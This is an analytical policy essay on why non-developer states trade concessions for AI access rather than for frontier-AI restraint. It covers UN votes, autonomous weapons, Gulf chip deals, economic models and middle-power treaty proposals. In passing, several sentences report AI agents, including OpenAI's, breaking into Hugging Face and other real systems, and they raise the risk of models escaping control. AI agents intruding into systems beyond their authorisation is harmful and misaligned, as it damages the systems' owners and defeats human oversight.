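On autonomous weapons, India's situation is closer to that of the developer states than to Kenya's. Its rivals China and Pakistan have nuclear weapons, and a ban could prevent it from building weapons it wants. India abstained in 2024, and Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) noted that many of the abstaining states were investing heavily in military AI. That statement does not cover every abstaining state or give a figure for India's spending.

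### AI in nuclear command

In December 2025 the General Assembly also demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. This demand bears directly on catastrophe risk. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Voting against does not necessarily mean that they want a machine to decide on a launch. Britain, France and the United States had said in 2022 that they would keep people in control of such decisions, but they were unwilling to let the Assembly demand it.

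Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons but builds no frontier AI, made a similar demand at the Security Council in November 2026. Its ambassador, Syed Haider Shah, said that decisions to use nuclear weapons must remain under human control and that nobody should use AI to target nuclear command systems, A News reported. These limits would also bind Pakistan's own forces, so it would give up more under them than under a requirement to test American models. He also asked that developing countries take part in developing new technologies, a request compatible with the limits.

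### Why weapons are easier than frontier AI

People can easily imagine the victim of an autonomous weapon's mistake, such as a farmer killed by a drone that takes him for a soldier. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) describes alarm about the use of these weapons in Sudan, Ukraine and the Middle East. By contrast, mass deaths from a frontier model that escapes control are still a prediction, and the main victim of the July break-in was a company.

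This difference could disappear quickly. If AI agents shut down a hospital or a power grid, ministers could point to victims, and several governments asked for tests after much smaller harm. But relying on this is risky, because an irreversible loss of control might come without an earlier, smaller disaster that people recognise as a warning.

Autonomous weapons are also easier to define than frontier models. On 4 September 2026, a CCW expert group adopted by consensus a final report with elements for a future agreement, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) adds that the text includes a definition. The September call set no capability threshold for frontier models. Negotiators could agree on one but would have to revise it as models changed.

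What states would have to give up probably explains more of the difference. Most supporters of a weapons ban would lose very little. Kenya, for example, may want a frontier model for its schools and clinics, but it does not need autonomous weapons for either. A government can therefore oppose autonomous weapons without giving up the technology it hopes will help its economy.

Support has been weaker among states with more to lose from a ban. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine, which all had a war in or near their territory, abstained in 2024. Türkiye, which exports military drones, abstained in 2024 and 2025. Yet Estonia, Latvia and Türkiye signed the September call. These governments were more willing to ask for limits on a technology they do not build than on one their armies might need.

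By 2025, of the six states in or near the war, only Poland still abstained. The others may have become less worried about a ban, or may have found that year's mild text easy to accept.

These states could also give up little by asking for restraint on frontier AI, if the demand were narrow. Dario Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would take nothing useful from Kenya or Brazil, and a short test before release would only make them wait a little longer. A long delay or a limit on capabilities could deprive them of more, because the model that a government fears may also be the one it wants for its hospitals.

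Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty have precedents. Governments banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, each time negotiating outside the CCW after its consensus rule had prevented a ban there. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. The CCW has also had successes, including a 1995 protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently, which governments agreed before armies had widely adopted such weapons.

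A mine treaty can do some good without the largest producers, because its members stop using, buying and storing mines. A frontier AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out nearly every company it was meant to restrain. Its members could still agree not to buy untested models, but they would then be giving up access to the technology, which most signatories of the mine treaty never had to do.

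The mine treaty also shows that a ban can lose support when a threat grows. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left it, citing the danger from Russia. Finland, which helped launch the September call, decided it might need mines. A government could likewise decide it might need a powerful AI model if it expected an enemy to have one.

Campaigners have had a long time to lobby governments, since the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons came after ten years of international discussion. In 2023, Stop Killer Robots helped organise a Caribbean conference on these weapons with the regional bloc CARICOM's security agency, the attorney general's office of Trinidad and Tobago and the Buddhist organisation SGI. That October, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross jointly called for a treaty by 2026. A year later, Stop Killer Robots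 (2024) counted more than 120 states in favour of negotiating a binding agreement.

People worried about frontier AI could copy most of this. Regional conferences are cheap compared with data centres, and a small foreign ministry is more likely to take a position if someone has helped it understand the subject. But they would find it much harder to take ten years, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face less than four years after the company released ChatGPT.

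### What the majority has obtained

There is little sign that the votes have changed what the military powers build. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, cites growing reports that armed forces are testing, integrating and deploying autonomous weapons. Activists quoted in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* say drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread. International disapproval may have slowed their spread, but technical limits could explain their limited use equally well.

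The supporters' best chance of a negotiating mandate in 2026 was the CCW's five-yearly review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections to procedure led to the cancellation of several formal meetings, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. Under the consensus rule, any one of them could have blocked an agreement.

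After negotiating all night, the delegations reached a compromise early on 21 November. A group of government experts will spend two years developing an international instrument and will recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. She acknowledged that Guterres had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained to reporters that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

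Press reports put the number of governments seeking a binding treaty at about 100, well below the 163 that had voted for negotiations in October. Part of the gap exists because only 128 states are parties to the CCW. A government can also vote for negotiations on "an instrument" while leaving open whether it should be binding, as India has tried to do.

In December 2026, there was a mandate to draft an instrument by 2028 but no commitment to make it law. Supporters could negotiate outside the CCW, as they did over mines, or take the subject to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. The Arms Control Association says they first turned to the Assembly because of that voting rule. Either route could produce a treaty sooner, but the states with the most advanced autonomous weapons would be free not to join it.

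## Why access usually comes first

States that don't develop AI have made substantial concessions to get access to it, but none is known to have made any to get developers to be more cautious.

| Case | Main demand | Concession | Result by December 2026 | Restraint demand on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G77 at the UN | Money, skills, computing power, technology transfer | Unspecified "flexibility" in 2025 | A Panel, a Dialogue and favourable wording, but no known government money for the proposed fund | None |
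| India | Shared AI resources, investment, secure supply chains | Alignment with the United States in Pax Silica | Membership, investment pledges, voluntary company promises | None at its own summit |
| Brazil | Technology transfer abroad, rules for platforms at home | Tax relief for data centres; minerals offered on terms | Supportive summit texts; AI bill still in Congress | A testing and documentation duty in that bill |
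| African Union and members | Infrastructure, finance, skills, data | Little as a bloc; Kenya offered a site and geothermal power | A $60 billion fund on paper and scattered projects | Kenya and South Africa signed the September call |
| UAE | American AI chips | Chinese suppliers, investment in the United States, promised American ownership of G42 | Chip imports without a licence | Signed the September call; no known condition in its deals |
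| Saudi Arabia | American AI chips | An investment pledge of almost $1 trillion | A licence for up to 35,000 chips | None known in 2026 |
| September call, 20 countries | Mandatory tests and shared expertise | None | Support from Guterres, rejection by Trump | Tests before deployment |
| Autonomous weapons majority | Limits on weapons | None for most supporters | A mandate to draft an instrument by 2028 | None, because the limits concern weapons |

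A good explanation has to account for the bargains, in which states gave something up in exchange for access but never for restraint. It also has to account for some omissions. The G77, for example, would have given up almost nothing by adding a sentence about testing to its Geneva statement, but it didn't add one.

### A private gain and a shared one

When the UAE won the right to import chips without a licence, it kept the benefit for itself. If it had won safety tests for frontier models instead, Kenya and Norway would also have been a little safer, without contributing anything. Economists call this kind of benefit, which nobody can be kept from enjoying, a public good. They expect people to contribute too little to public goods, because each person hopes that someone else will.

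An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a state has enough bargaining power to press only one request, and gains and losses are measured in years of its GDP.

- If it asks for access, it has a 50% chance of a gain worth 0.1 years of GDP. The request is worth 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.
- If it asks for restraint, it cuts the probability of a catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. A catastrophe would cost it 100 years of GDP, so the request is worth 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01.

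Access is worth five times as much to this state as lower catastrophe risk, even though it considers a catastrophe a thousand times worse than missing out on the technology.

Now suppose twenty such states all ask for restraint and their effects add up. The probability of catastrophe falls by 0.2 percentage points, and each state gains 0.2, four times what it would have gained from access. Restraint becomes the better choice once six states ask for it, since with five, each state would gain only as much as from access.

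Each of the twenty still has a reason to drop out. If the other nineteen keep asking for restraint, a state that switches to access gets 0.19 from their efforts plus 0.05 of its own, or 0.24, more than the 0.2 it would get by staying. If all of them reason this way, they end up with 0.05 each. Even if they agree that joint restraint is better, they may still fail to achieve it unless they have some way to hold one another to it.

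The result depends on how much one state can do alone. A state that could cut the risk by more than 0.05 percentage points would prefer restraint whatever the others did. Nobody can measure this, and the effects of several states may not simply add together, because a developer might ignore five governments but listen to twenty. The UAE, which hosts a large campus for OpenAI, probably has more influence than most. But its leaders thought it also had far more than 0.05 to gain from chips.

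This explanation fits the bargains well. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and India traded things they valued for gains they would not have to share. It also fits the votes on autonomous weapons, where most supporters had no private gain to give up. The September signatories didn't face the same choice as the twenty states in the example, because they gave up no access to ask for tests.

The explanation doesn't fit Geneva. In the example, a state has to choose because it has only enough bargaining power for one request. The G77 was not bargaining in Geneva, so a government that thought tests would help, even slightly, had little reason to leave them out. Something else must explain the bloc's silence, perhaps China's membership or a belief that tests would do its members more harm than good.

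### What a poorer country might risk

Income could matter too, since a poor country with few doctors and unreliable power might reasonably accept more danger for a chance to catch up. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones built a simple model of this trade-off, in which AI raises consumption but may also kill everyone.

He starts with a utility function, a formula that turns a person's consumption, c, into a measure of how well off that person is. Death counts as zero. In one version of the model, the function is u(c) = 7 − 1/c, where c = 1 is average American consumption today, about $40,000 a year.

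The shape of the function comes from a standard assumption about how quickly the benefit of extra consumption declines. As c grows, 1/c shrinks towards zero, so utility rises ever more slowly and never goes above 7. Even infinite consumption would raise an average American's utility only from 6 to 7.

The number 7 comes from evidence on what Americans will pay to avoid dying. Jones values a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption. In the model, a year of life is worth 7c − 1 times consumption, or 6 times when c is 1.

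A country would accept a risk of extinction for a given gain up to the point where the chance of surviving multiplied by the new utility equals the old utility. The largest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − u(old)/u(new). The table applies this formula to a rich country with average American consumption and a poor country with a quarter of that. The last column uses logarithmic utility, which Jones also considers and under which extra consumption loses its value more slowly. With the same calibration, it is u(c) = 6 + log c.

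| Country and gain | Utility before and after | Accepted risk, u = 7 − 1/c | Accepted risk, log utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, consumption up 50% (1 to 1.5) | 6 to 6.33 | about 5% | about 6% |
| Poor, consumption up 50% (0.25 to 0.375) | 3 to 4.33 | about 31% | about 8% |
| Poor, consumption up 5% (0.25 to 0.2625) | 3 to 3.19 | about 6% | about 1% |

The rich country's figure is close to Jones's result. His simple model uses the same curve and assumes growth of 10% a year and a 1% risk of extinction for each year of using AI. In that model, it is best to stop using AI after consumption has risen by 57%, at a total risk of about 4%. He says he made up the risk figures, so they illustrate the trade-off and aren't forecasts.

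On the first curve, the poor country accepts six times as much risk as the rich one for the same percentage gain. Jones says extra consumption means more to people who have little, so they would be more willing to risk their lives for much higher living standards.

But the size of the difference depends heavily on the curve. With log utility, the poor country accepts only slightly more risk than the rich one. The first curve is also a poor fit for poor countries. At c = 0.25 it values a year of life at only 0.75 years of consumption, and Jones notes that this value should not fall below one, since anyone would give up their consumption to stay alive to consume. Below one-seventh of American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, utility turns negative, which would mean that people were better off dead. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) puts Kenya's GDP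 per person at about $2,200. Even allowing for lower prices in Kenya, the curve comes near to implying this about ordinary Kenyans, so it is being applied to incomes too low for it. The 31% is better read as showing the direction of the difference than as an estimate of its size.

The last row of the table matters most for anyone who hopes to win a poor country's support for caution by offering it technology. A country that gets nothing from AI has no reason to accept any risk from it. The country accepts a risk of about 6% when it expects to gain 5%, and 31% when it expects to gain 50%. Winning access can therefore raise the risk a state will accept, because access gives the state a stake in AI going ahead quickly.

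This effect comes from gains that a country still expects. Once it has a gain that nobody can take away, it is richer and has more to lose. If the poor country's consumption has already risen to 0.375, it accepts a catastrophe risk of about 17% for a further 50% rise, down from 31% for the first. A government may therefore be more careful if it already has a working clinic, and less careful if it has been promised a data centre.

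Official estimates of AI's potential benefits to poorer countries differ enough to move a state from one row of the table to another. The International Monetary Fund's estimate of 4% for sub-Saharan Africa is close to the 5% row, while the World Bank's century of development in a decade is well beyond the 50% row. If the poor country expected to reach American consumption, its utility would double from 3 to 6, and it would accept a 50% risk on the first curve. A minister who quotes only the larger estimate, without its conditions, could take the danger too lightly.

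Longer lives could matter more than higher consumption. In a second model, Jones assumes that AI also halves the death rate. With the same degree of risk aversion, the acceptable risk rises from about 5% to 29%, because longer lives lose value more slowly than extra consumption. He used American numbers, but countries where many people die young presumably have more to gain from better medicine.

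Jones acknowledges that his model leaves out spending on safety, which might lower the risk, and the option of waiting until the risk has fallen. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, although many people think the risk of extinction is worse.

Other omissions matter more for non-developer states. In the model, a single planner decides whether the world uses AI and can avoid the danger by refusing. Kenya can't, because if it turns down a data centre, OpenAI will still train its next model in Texas, and Kenyans will bear the risk without the gain. The formula describes what a country would accept if it could choose for the whole world, so it cannot predict what a country without that power will demand.

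The model also ties the gains and the risk to the same technology. For a poor country, they may come from different technology. Much of the gain could come from putting existing AI models into schools and clinics, while much of the catastrophe risk comes from building more powerful ones. A government could consistently want fast access to existing models and slower development of more powerful ones, provided it believed that restraint would apply only to the latter.

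The cases only modestly support income as an explanation for what states ask for. Most of the September signatories listed by the President of the Republic of Finland are rich. But Kenya signed, while Brazil and Saudi Arabia, which are much richer, did not. The UAE is richer still, and it spent years bargaining for chips before it signed. If income were decisive, the Gulf states would have been the first to ask for restraint in return for their money.

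### What people believe about AI

A government will not bargain over a danger it doesn't believe in. Public opinion is the easiest kind of belief to compare between countries. Poushter and colleagues compared it for the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, by surveying 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, and 5,023 Americans in June. Interviewers worked by telephone in most of the richer countries and face to face in Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and several others.

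In the median country, 34% of people said the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, rather than more excited than concerned or equally both. The share was 50% in the United States, 48% in Brazil, 31% in Kenya, 30% in South Africa, 24% in Nigeria and 19% in India.

Public concern in 2025 was almost no help in predicting which governments would ask for tests in 2026. In the eight surveyed countries that signed the September call, an average of 35% of people were mainly concerned, compared with 33% in the sixteen other non-developer countries. India's low figure seems to fit the declaration from its summit, which left out severe risk. But Brazil's government did not sign the call, even though its people are among the most worried in the survey.

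One reason is that the question was about daily life. Someone may worry about losing a job or seeing fake videos and never have thought about a model escaping its developer's control. Many people had hardly thought about AI. Only 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans had heard or read a lot about it, and India and Kenya were the only countries surveyed where fewer than half had heard even a little. Awareness tended to be higher in countries with higher GDP per person (a correlation of 0.81).

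The wording of the questions can even change which regions look worried. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that people in Asia and Latin America were more likely on average to think AI has more benefits than drawbacks, and were more excited about products and services that use it. Yet Brazil ranks near the top of Pew's list for concern. Pew made people weigh concern against excitement, whereas Ipsos found that many people felt both. A Brazilian could like an AI app and still dread the spread of AI through daily life. Neither survey measures support for delaying a frontier model.

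Officials' beliefs probably matter more than public opinion, but there is less evidence about them. Before the New Delhi summit, the Global Network Initiative, which works on technology and human rights, and the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi consulted people from governments, companies, universities and civil society on four continents. Mago and Tewari, who wrote up the results, report that a narrow focus on long-term or existential risks "needs to be complemented" by attention to immediate harms. They wanted better access to computing power, data and skills so that countries could build models with their own safeguards.

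People who choose a word as mild as "complemented" are objecting to a safety agenda that has room for little besides existential risks, without denying that those risks exist. The consultations are also better evidence of what people who attend such events think than of how a finance ministry decides what to trade for chips.

Few governments outside the race have specialists who can judge how dangerous a frontier model is. The September signatories relied on warnings from "leading scientists and executives", most of whom live in countries that already have the technology.

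This makes it more reasonable than it may seem in London or San Francisco to suspect, as Pakistan's foreign minister did at the Security Council, that safety rules keep latecomers out. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent. It let five states keep their nuclear weapons while the other members promised never to acquire any, and India never joined.

Ordinary people may be less suspicious than their diplomats. In Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025), a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 27% for China and 53% for the European Union. But majorities in India, Kenya and Nigeria trusted the United States, according to The Media Line's *Global Survey Shows Wide Gaps in Public Trust Toward AI Regulation*. Even more Indians, 89%, trusted their own country, which gives an Indian government no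 reason to hand regulation to an international body.

Unlike the public-good argument, distrust can explain the silence in Geneva. If a government expects a rule on testing to be used against its own companies, it has a reason to leave the rule out even when it could ask for it without giving anything up in return. Ignorance is a weaker explanation, because several of the bloc's members had endorsed the Bletchley warning about catastrophe.

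South Africa's signature on the call is the best evidence that beliefs can change what a government asks for. In the ten months between its G20 summit and signing, the country had not become noticeably richer or less dependent on foreign technology, but AI agents had broken into real systems. The call also protected access to AI's benefits, so these incidents may not be the only reason South Africa signed.

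### Suppliers who can retaliate

A state that runs its ministries on American models and chips has to consider how Washington might respond if the state defied it. Uppsala University (2026) describes the dilemma for mid-sized economies. They can either adopt foreign frontier AI and accept the risk that whoever controls it will restrict the service or withhold the best capabilities, or limit their use of it and risk falling irreversibly behind, economically and militarily.

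The American order that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026 may have made other governments more careful, though it was not a punishment for anything they had asked for. It also made them want access more. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes the suspension as confirming European worries about dependence and giving Brussels a new reason to seek technological sovereignty. A government that fears losing its supplier will usually look for a second one, or try to build its own models, before it asks anyone to slow down.

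The threat can have an effect without anyone stating it. UAE officials know that G42's licence-free access runs out in April 2027, and they can see that the months before a renewal are a bad time to antagonise the Commerce Department.

Yet the UAE signed the September call soon after it won its new export status, and India voted for Russia's draft resolution without visible harm to its place in Pax Silica. Both evidently judged that they could disagree with Washington at the UN without losing access to the technology, and so far they seem to have been right.

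Dependence better explains what states leave out of their contracts than what they leave out of their speeches. The September signatories shared the risk of annoying Washington. But if the UAE told OpenAI that it could not run a model in Abu Dhabi until someone had tested it, the UAE alone would be in dispute with the company, and possibly with the American government too.

States should be less afraid of the developers than of Washington, at least over testing. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that some of the largest AI companies pledged with governments in Paris on 9 November to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings of serious incidents. A state that asked for such tests in a contract would be asking companies for something some of them had already promised. If states still don't ask, they are either afraid of Washington or not very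 interested in the tests.

### Whether safety helps adoption

All of these explanations assume that access and safety compete, but Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argue in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* that lasting innovation depends on safety, because people and investors avoid technology they don't trust. On this view, a government that asks for access and says little about safety has misjudged its own interests.

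Their best example is M-PESA, the Kenyan service that lets people send money by mobile phone. They say its security and institutional backing reassured users, so it spread widely and changed the economy. They mention the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost more than $2 billion and never produced power, as a warning about importing technology without regard to local risks. They also cite the 2022 ransomware attack on Costa Rica, which hit more than twenty government agencies and cost the country about 2.4% of its annual GDP.

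A loss of 2.4% is more than half of what the IMF thinks AI might add to sub-Saharan Africa's output over ten years. A country that connects its tax office and hospitals to AI without securing them could lose much of the benefit in a single month. The argument seems right for this kind of safety, and governments that treat security as a luxury are making an expensive mistake.

We can learn less from these examples about restraint on frontier developers. M-PESA's security protected its own customers, so the company that paid for it also profited from it. A test that stops a model from helping someone build a biological weapon mostly protects people who will never use the model, and it doesn't improve the diagnoses of a hospital that buys the model. Safety helps adoption when it benefits the adopter, and the problem in the first worked example arises when the benefit goes to everyone else.

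Access can come with safeguards. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) collects several proposals from a workshop held before the New Delhi summit. One is public AI infrastructure, with shared models and data that have safety standards built in from the start. Another is modelled on global health, where patent pools and cheaper licences for poorer countries widened access to medicines. Under a similar arrangement, a developer could license a powerful model cheaply to a health ministry but keep it on its own servers, so that the developer could still correct or withdraw it.

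But the same workshop asked the summit's signatories to commit to open models, and it wanted safeguards so that openness would not spread risks. These aims are easy to reconcile for a small translation model, but they conflict for a model that can attack computer networks, because a user can strip out the safeguards after downloading it. A government then has to choose between open access to the model and effective safeguards.

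There is little sign that governments see safety and access as complements. If they did, they would probably write safety terms into their access deals without being pressed. The UAE's public chip deals contain no tests for models, and Brazil's data-centre scheme has no safety condition. Costa Rica is not on the Finnish list, even though the 2022 attack gave it as much reason as any country to fear more capable hackers. It may not have been asked, however.

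### What would separate the explanations

Several explanations can be true at once, and the events of 2026 make them hard to distinguish. The UAE secured its chips in the same month that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so it may have signed in September because it feared retaliation less, because it believed more strongly in the danger, or both. Cases where only one thing changed would be better evidence.

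- If the main obstacle is that safety benefits everyone, states should accept costly conditions on developers when they know that enough others will do the same, and refuse when they don't.
- If income matters most, states should ask for more restraint as they grow richer, even when their suppliers and their experts stay the same. A large promised gain from AI should make them ask for less.
- If the obstacle is doubt about the danger, a government should change its demands after its own experts have tested a frontier model, without any new offer of technology. Kenya's membership of the testing network gives it a chance to do this.
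- If the obstacle is distrust, the same test should attract more support when developing countries help to run it and it applies equally to American and Chinese companies.
- If states fear retaliation, they should speak more freely once they have a second supplier or a licence that nobody can easily revoke. They should also ask for more in private than in public, which outsiders would find hard to check.
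- If safety and access are complements, buyers should start to pay more for tested models, and should keep testing clauses in their contracts even when a cheaper supplier offers to drop them.

The UAE will soon provide one of these tests. If it leaves safety terms out of its deals because it fears Washington, we would expect it to stay quiet about frontier AI until G42's status is settled in April 2027, then become bolder. If G42 gets a permanent licence and the UAE still asks OpenAI for no safety terms, fear will be a much less convincing explanation.

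## What the pattern means for plans that rely on these states

Several people have drawn up plans in which non-developer states make frontier AI safer. The modest plans build on what these states already host, buy or vote on. The most ambitious would have them cut off trade with any country that tries to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. So far these states have given up much only in return for access, so each plan needs either a reason they would do the same for safety or a role that requires little of them.

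### Where developing countries might matter

In *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023), Abungu, Malonza and Adan objected that research on governing catastrophic AI risk dealt almost entirely with the United States, China and Europe. They made four claims to support their argument that countries such as India and Singapore could be "fairly consequential".

One claim was that these countries might house the computers that train dangerous models. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* cites India's 18 public supercomputers, the best of which ranked 75th in the world, and plans by Amazon and Microsoft for Indian data centres of over a gigawatt each. It assumes a site needs at least 10 megawatts to train the most capable models. The first section of Stargate UAE is twenty times that size, so large sites have appeared outside the developer states. But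 the UAE, which depended on Washington for the chips, has not publicly used its position as host to require tests.

Another claim concerned human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. If much of this rating takes place in Kenya or India, governments there could regulate it. This is the weakest of the four claims, because none of the governments in these cases is known to have made safety a condition of such work, and a company can move it abroad quickly.

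Abungu and colleagues also worried that someone in these countries might download an open model and train it further until it became dangerous. That has become more plausible, since several governments now build their own models on foreign open ones. However, a state would have to police this risk at home, and doing so wouldn't give it any leverage over OpenAI.

The claim about international rules has held up best. Abungu and colleagues based it on two precedents. In climate talks, developing countries argued that moving away from fossil fuels would hold back their growth, and in talks on patents they argued that public health should come first. The climate talks produced the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which required emission cuts only from richer countries, but the United States never ratified it. The G77 has had a similar kind of success with AI, obtaining a UN panel and dialogue that the United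 States does not want.

Abungu and colleagues also asked what would happen if these countries decided that highly capable AI was crucial to their development. The G77 came close to saying so in Geneva. Developing countries may therefore have as much influence as Abungu and colleagues expected, but use much of it to spread the technology.

### A treaty that starts at 20%

Two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, have proposed an agreement that middle powers could start without the United States or China. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and limit imports of AI services from them. If a country continued forbidden research, members would tighten these controls, then impose sanctions and eventually isolate its economy. In extreme cases they would claim a right of self-defence. Members would act together so that a superpower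 could not easily single one out for retaliation.

A superpower could avoid the penalties by joining a system for checking that nobody is building superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, drafted one such system in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

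The agreement would take effect once its members held at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population, so no state would bear the cost of a coalition too small to work. This sensibly addresses part of the public-good problem, because a state can promise to act without having to act alone. Once the trade measures began, though, each member would again be tempted to leave the cost to the others.

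The September 2026 signatories asked only for tests and shared oversight, far less than this agreement would require, but they are still the closest thing to an existing coalition. The shares below are approximate and use rounded national figures for 2024 at market exchange rates, with world GDP at about $111 trillion and world population at about 8.1 billion.

| Members | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Both thresholds met? |
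|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 countries at the September launch | 15% | 6% | No |
| Those 20 and India | 19% | 24% | No |
| Those 20, India and Brazil | 21% | 26% | Yes, barely |
| Those 20, India, Brazil and the African Union's members | 23% | 44% | Yes |
| Those 20, Brazil and the African Union's members, without India | 19% | 26% | No |
| Those 20 and the rest of the European Union | 24% | 9% | No |

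A difference of one percentage point should not carry much weight here, since exchange rates alone could produce it. The number of leaders endorsing the call had also grown to more than 30 by late October, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

The launch signatories will find the population threshold much harder to meet than the GDP threshold. Rich countries could close the GDP gap fairly easily. France and Britain alone would raise the signatories' share of world GDP to about 21%, but they would add less than 2% of the world's people. India has nearly 18%, so its membership would be enough to meet the population threshold. The group would then still be short on GDP, but adding Brazil, France or Britain could bring it to the threshold or slightly above.

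A coalition could manage without India, but it would need many more governments to agree. Even if the whole European Union joined the September signatories, the group would still be about 850 million people short. Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil together could fill that gap. So could African states other than Kenya and South Africa, if those that joined had about three-fifths of the combined population of these states.

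India is therefore the most valuable state to recruit, but it is also one of the least likely to join. It left severe risk out of the declaration from its own summit and has since joined Pax Silica. The agreement would require India to restrict AI trade with the United States and to limit the use of American AI services by the ministries and companies that now want them.

Population and GDP are also imperfect measures of what such a coalition could withhold. MIRI's technical governance team argues that an agreement can work without every country if its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. The Netherlands has about 0.2% of the world's people, but the most advanced chip factories depend on machines from a Dutch company, ASML. A coalition could pass both thresholds without Taiwan, South Korea or Japan and have far fewer chips to withhold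 than its GDP suggests.

### Leicht's objections

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that middle powers cannot do what these plans expect of them. He sees no way the American government would let another country dictate its AI policy, and he thinks the UN has no real power when a major power objects. He expects developers to enlist Washington against any rule in Europe's AI law that becomes burdensome. He also thinks that market rules influence foreign companies best when officials agree on them quietly, and that AI now attracts too much attention for that.

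His claim about Washington may be too strong as a general rule. Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order* recounts how Donald Trump threatened to invade Greenland and impose tariffs on countries that opposed him. Trump settled for a security pact after financial markets reacted badly and European governments showed they were ready to retaliate on trade. But those governments were defending an ally's territory, and no government has yet treated the testing of AI models as a comparable interest.

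Leicht also objects that the middle-power agreement gives a government that changes its mind no way to withdraw, and that it carries "great rewards for defection". Washington could offer one member chips, lower tariffs or military help. The UAE has already shown that a state will change its suppliers and investments for such an offer.

Supporters of the agreement concede that its first version does not deal with American pressure on individual members. They have suggested very heavy penalties for leaving, which might hold a coalition together but would make governments more reluctant to join. They put more faith in leaders' convictions, because a leader who expects superintelligence to destroy the state has little to gain from a trade deal. The reasoning is sound, but there is little evidence that many leaders believe this so strongly. Gabriel Alfour, who has promoted the proposal online,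 thinks a single country could once have made banning superintelligence its priority and led the others. He now finds that very hard to imagine.

Leicht also sees a conflict with national interest, because a government that uses its leverage on frontier safety has less left for its own companies, workers and security. He believes that safety advocates lose credibility when they ask governments to do this. Supporters reply that survival is a national interest, which is hard to deny, but Leicht responds that nobody has had much success persuading smaller governments with this argument.

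Much other advice to middle powers assumes that access comes first. ECFR's *Capability club* recommends that they first secure guaranteed access to frontier models. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that they exploit America's need for help against China. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* advises them to get technology with "fewer strings attached" by threatening to change suppliers. A government that took all this advice would use most of its leverage to get access, leaving little for the safety measures that advocates hope it will push for.

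Anthonio Oladimeji, replying to Leicht from a Nigerian perspective, rejects the choice between national interest and global safety, arguing that a Nigerian official who understands misuse and failures of oversight can both protect Nigerians better and contribute more in international talks. The argument works well for training and expertise, which benefit Nigeria whatever other countries do, but less well for a trade embargo, where Nigeria would bear a definite economic cost for a small share of an uncertain global benefit.

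Leicht argues that safety advocates should help these governments defend themselves against misuse, limit the economic damage from AI and avoid conflicts over it. He allows that middle powers might influence frontier development later if they first become stronger. But the most dangerous decisions might be made before they are strong enough, which is also the problem with Brazil's hope for a domestic industry.

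### Whether September weakened his case

The September call is hard to reconcile with the part of Leicht's argument about national interest. Leaders as different as William Ruto of Kenya, Anthony Albanese of Australia and the Emirati foreign minister evidently thought they could ask for tests without betraying their countries. The effort also continued after the call. According to Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026), leaders from 31 countries joined an online follow-up meeting on 28 October, where Romania's foreign minister offered to share expertise in groups on particular subjects.

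The call also did not visibly damage relations with Washington. Australia, Singapore and the UAE signed it and then, in November, joined the United States in signing the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains. UA.News' *US and nine countries sign AI supply chain security declaration* reports that officials expected Germany and the Netherlands, which had also signed the call, to follow.

Those signatures also show how different the call is from the agreement that Leicht criticised. States that had just asked for frontier AI to be controlled went on to secure the supply chains of the country that builds most of it. They could do both because the call contained no trade measures. Their conduct is therefore weak evidence of whether they would resist an American offer to defect.

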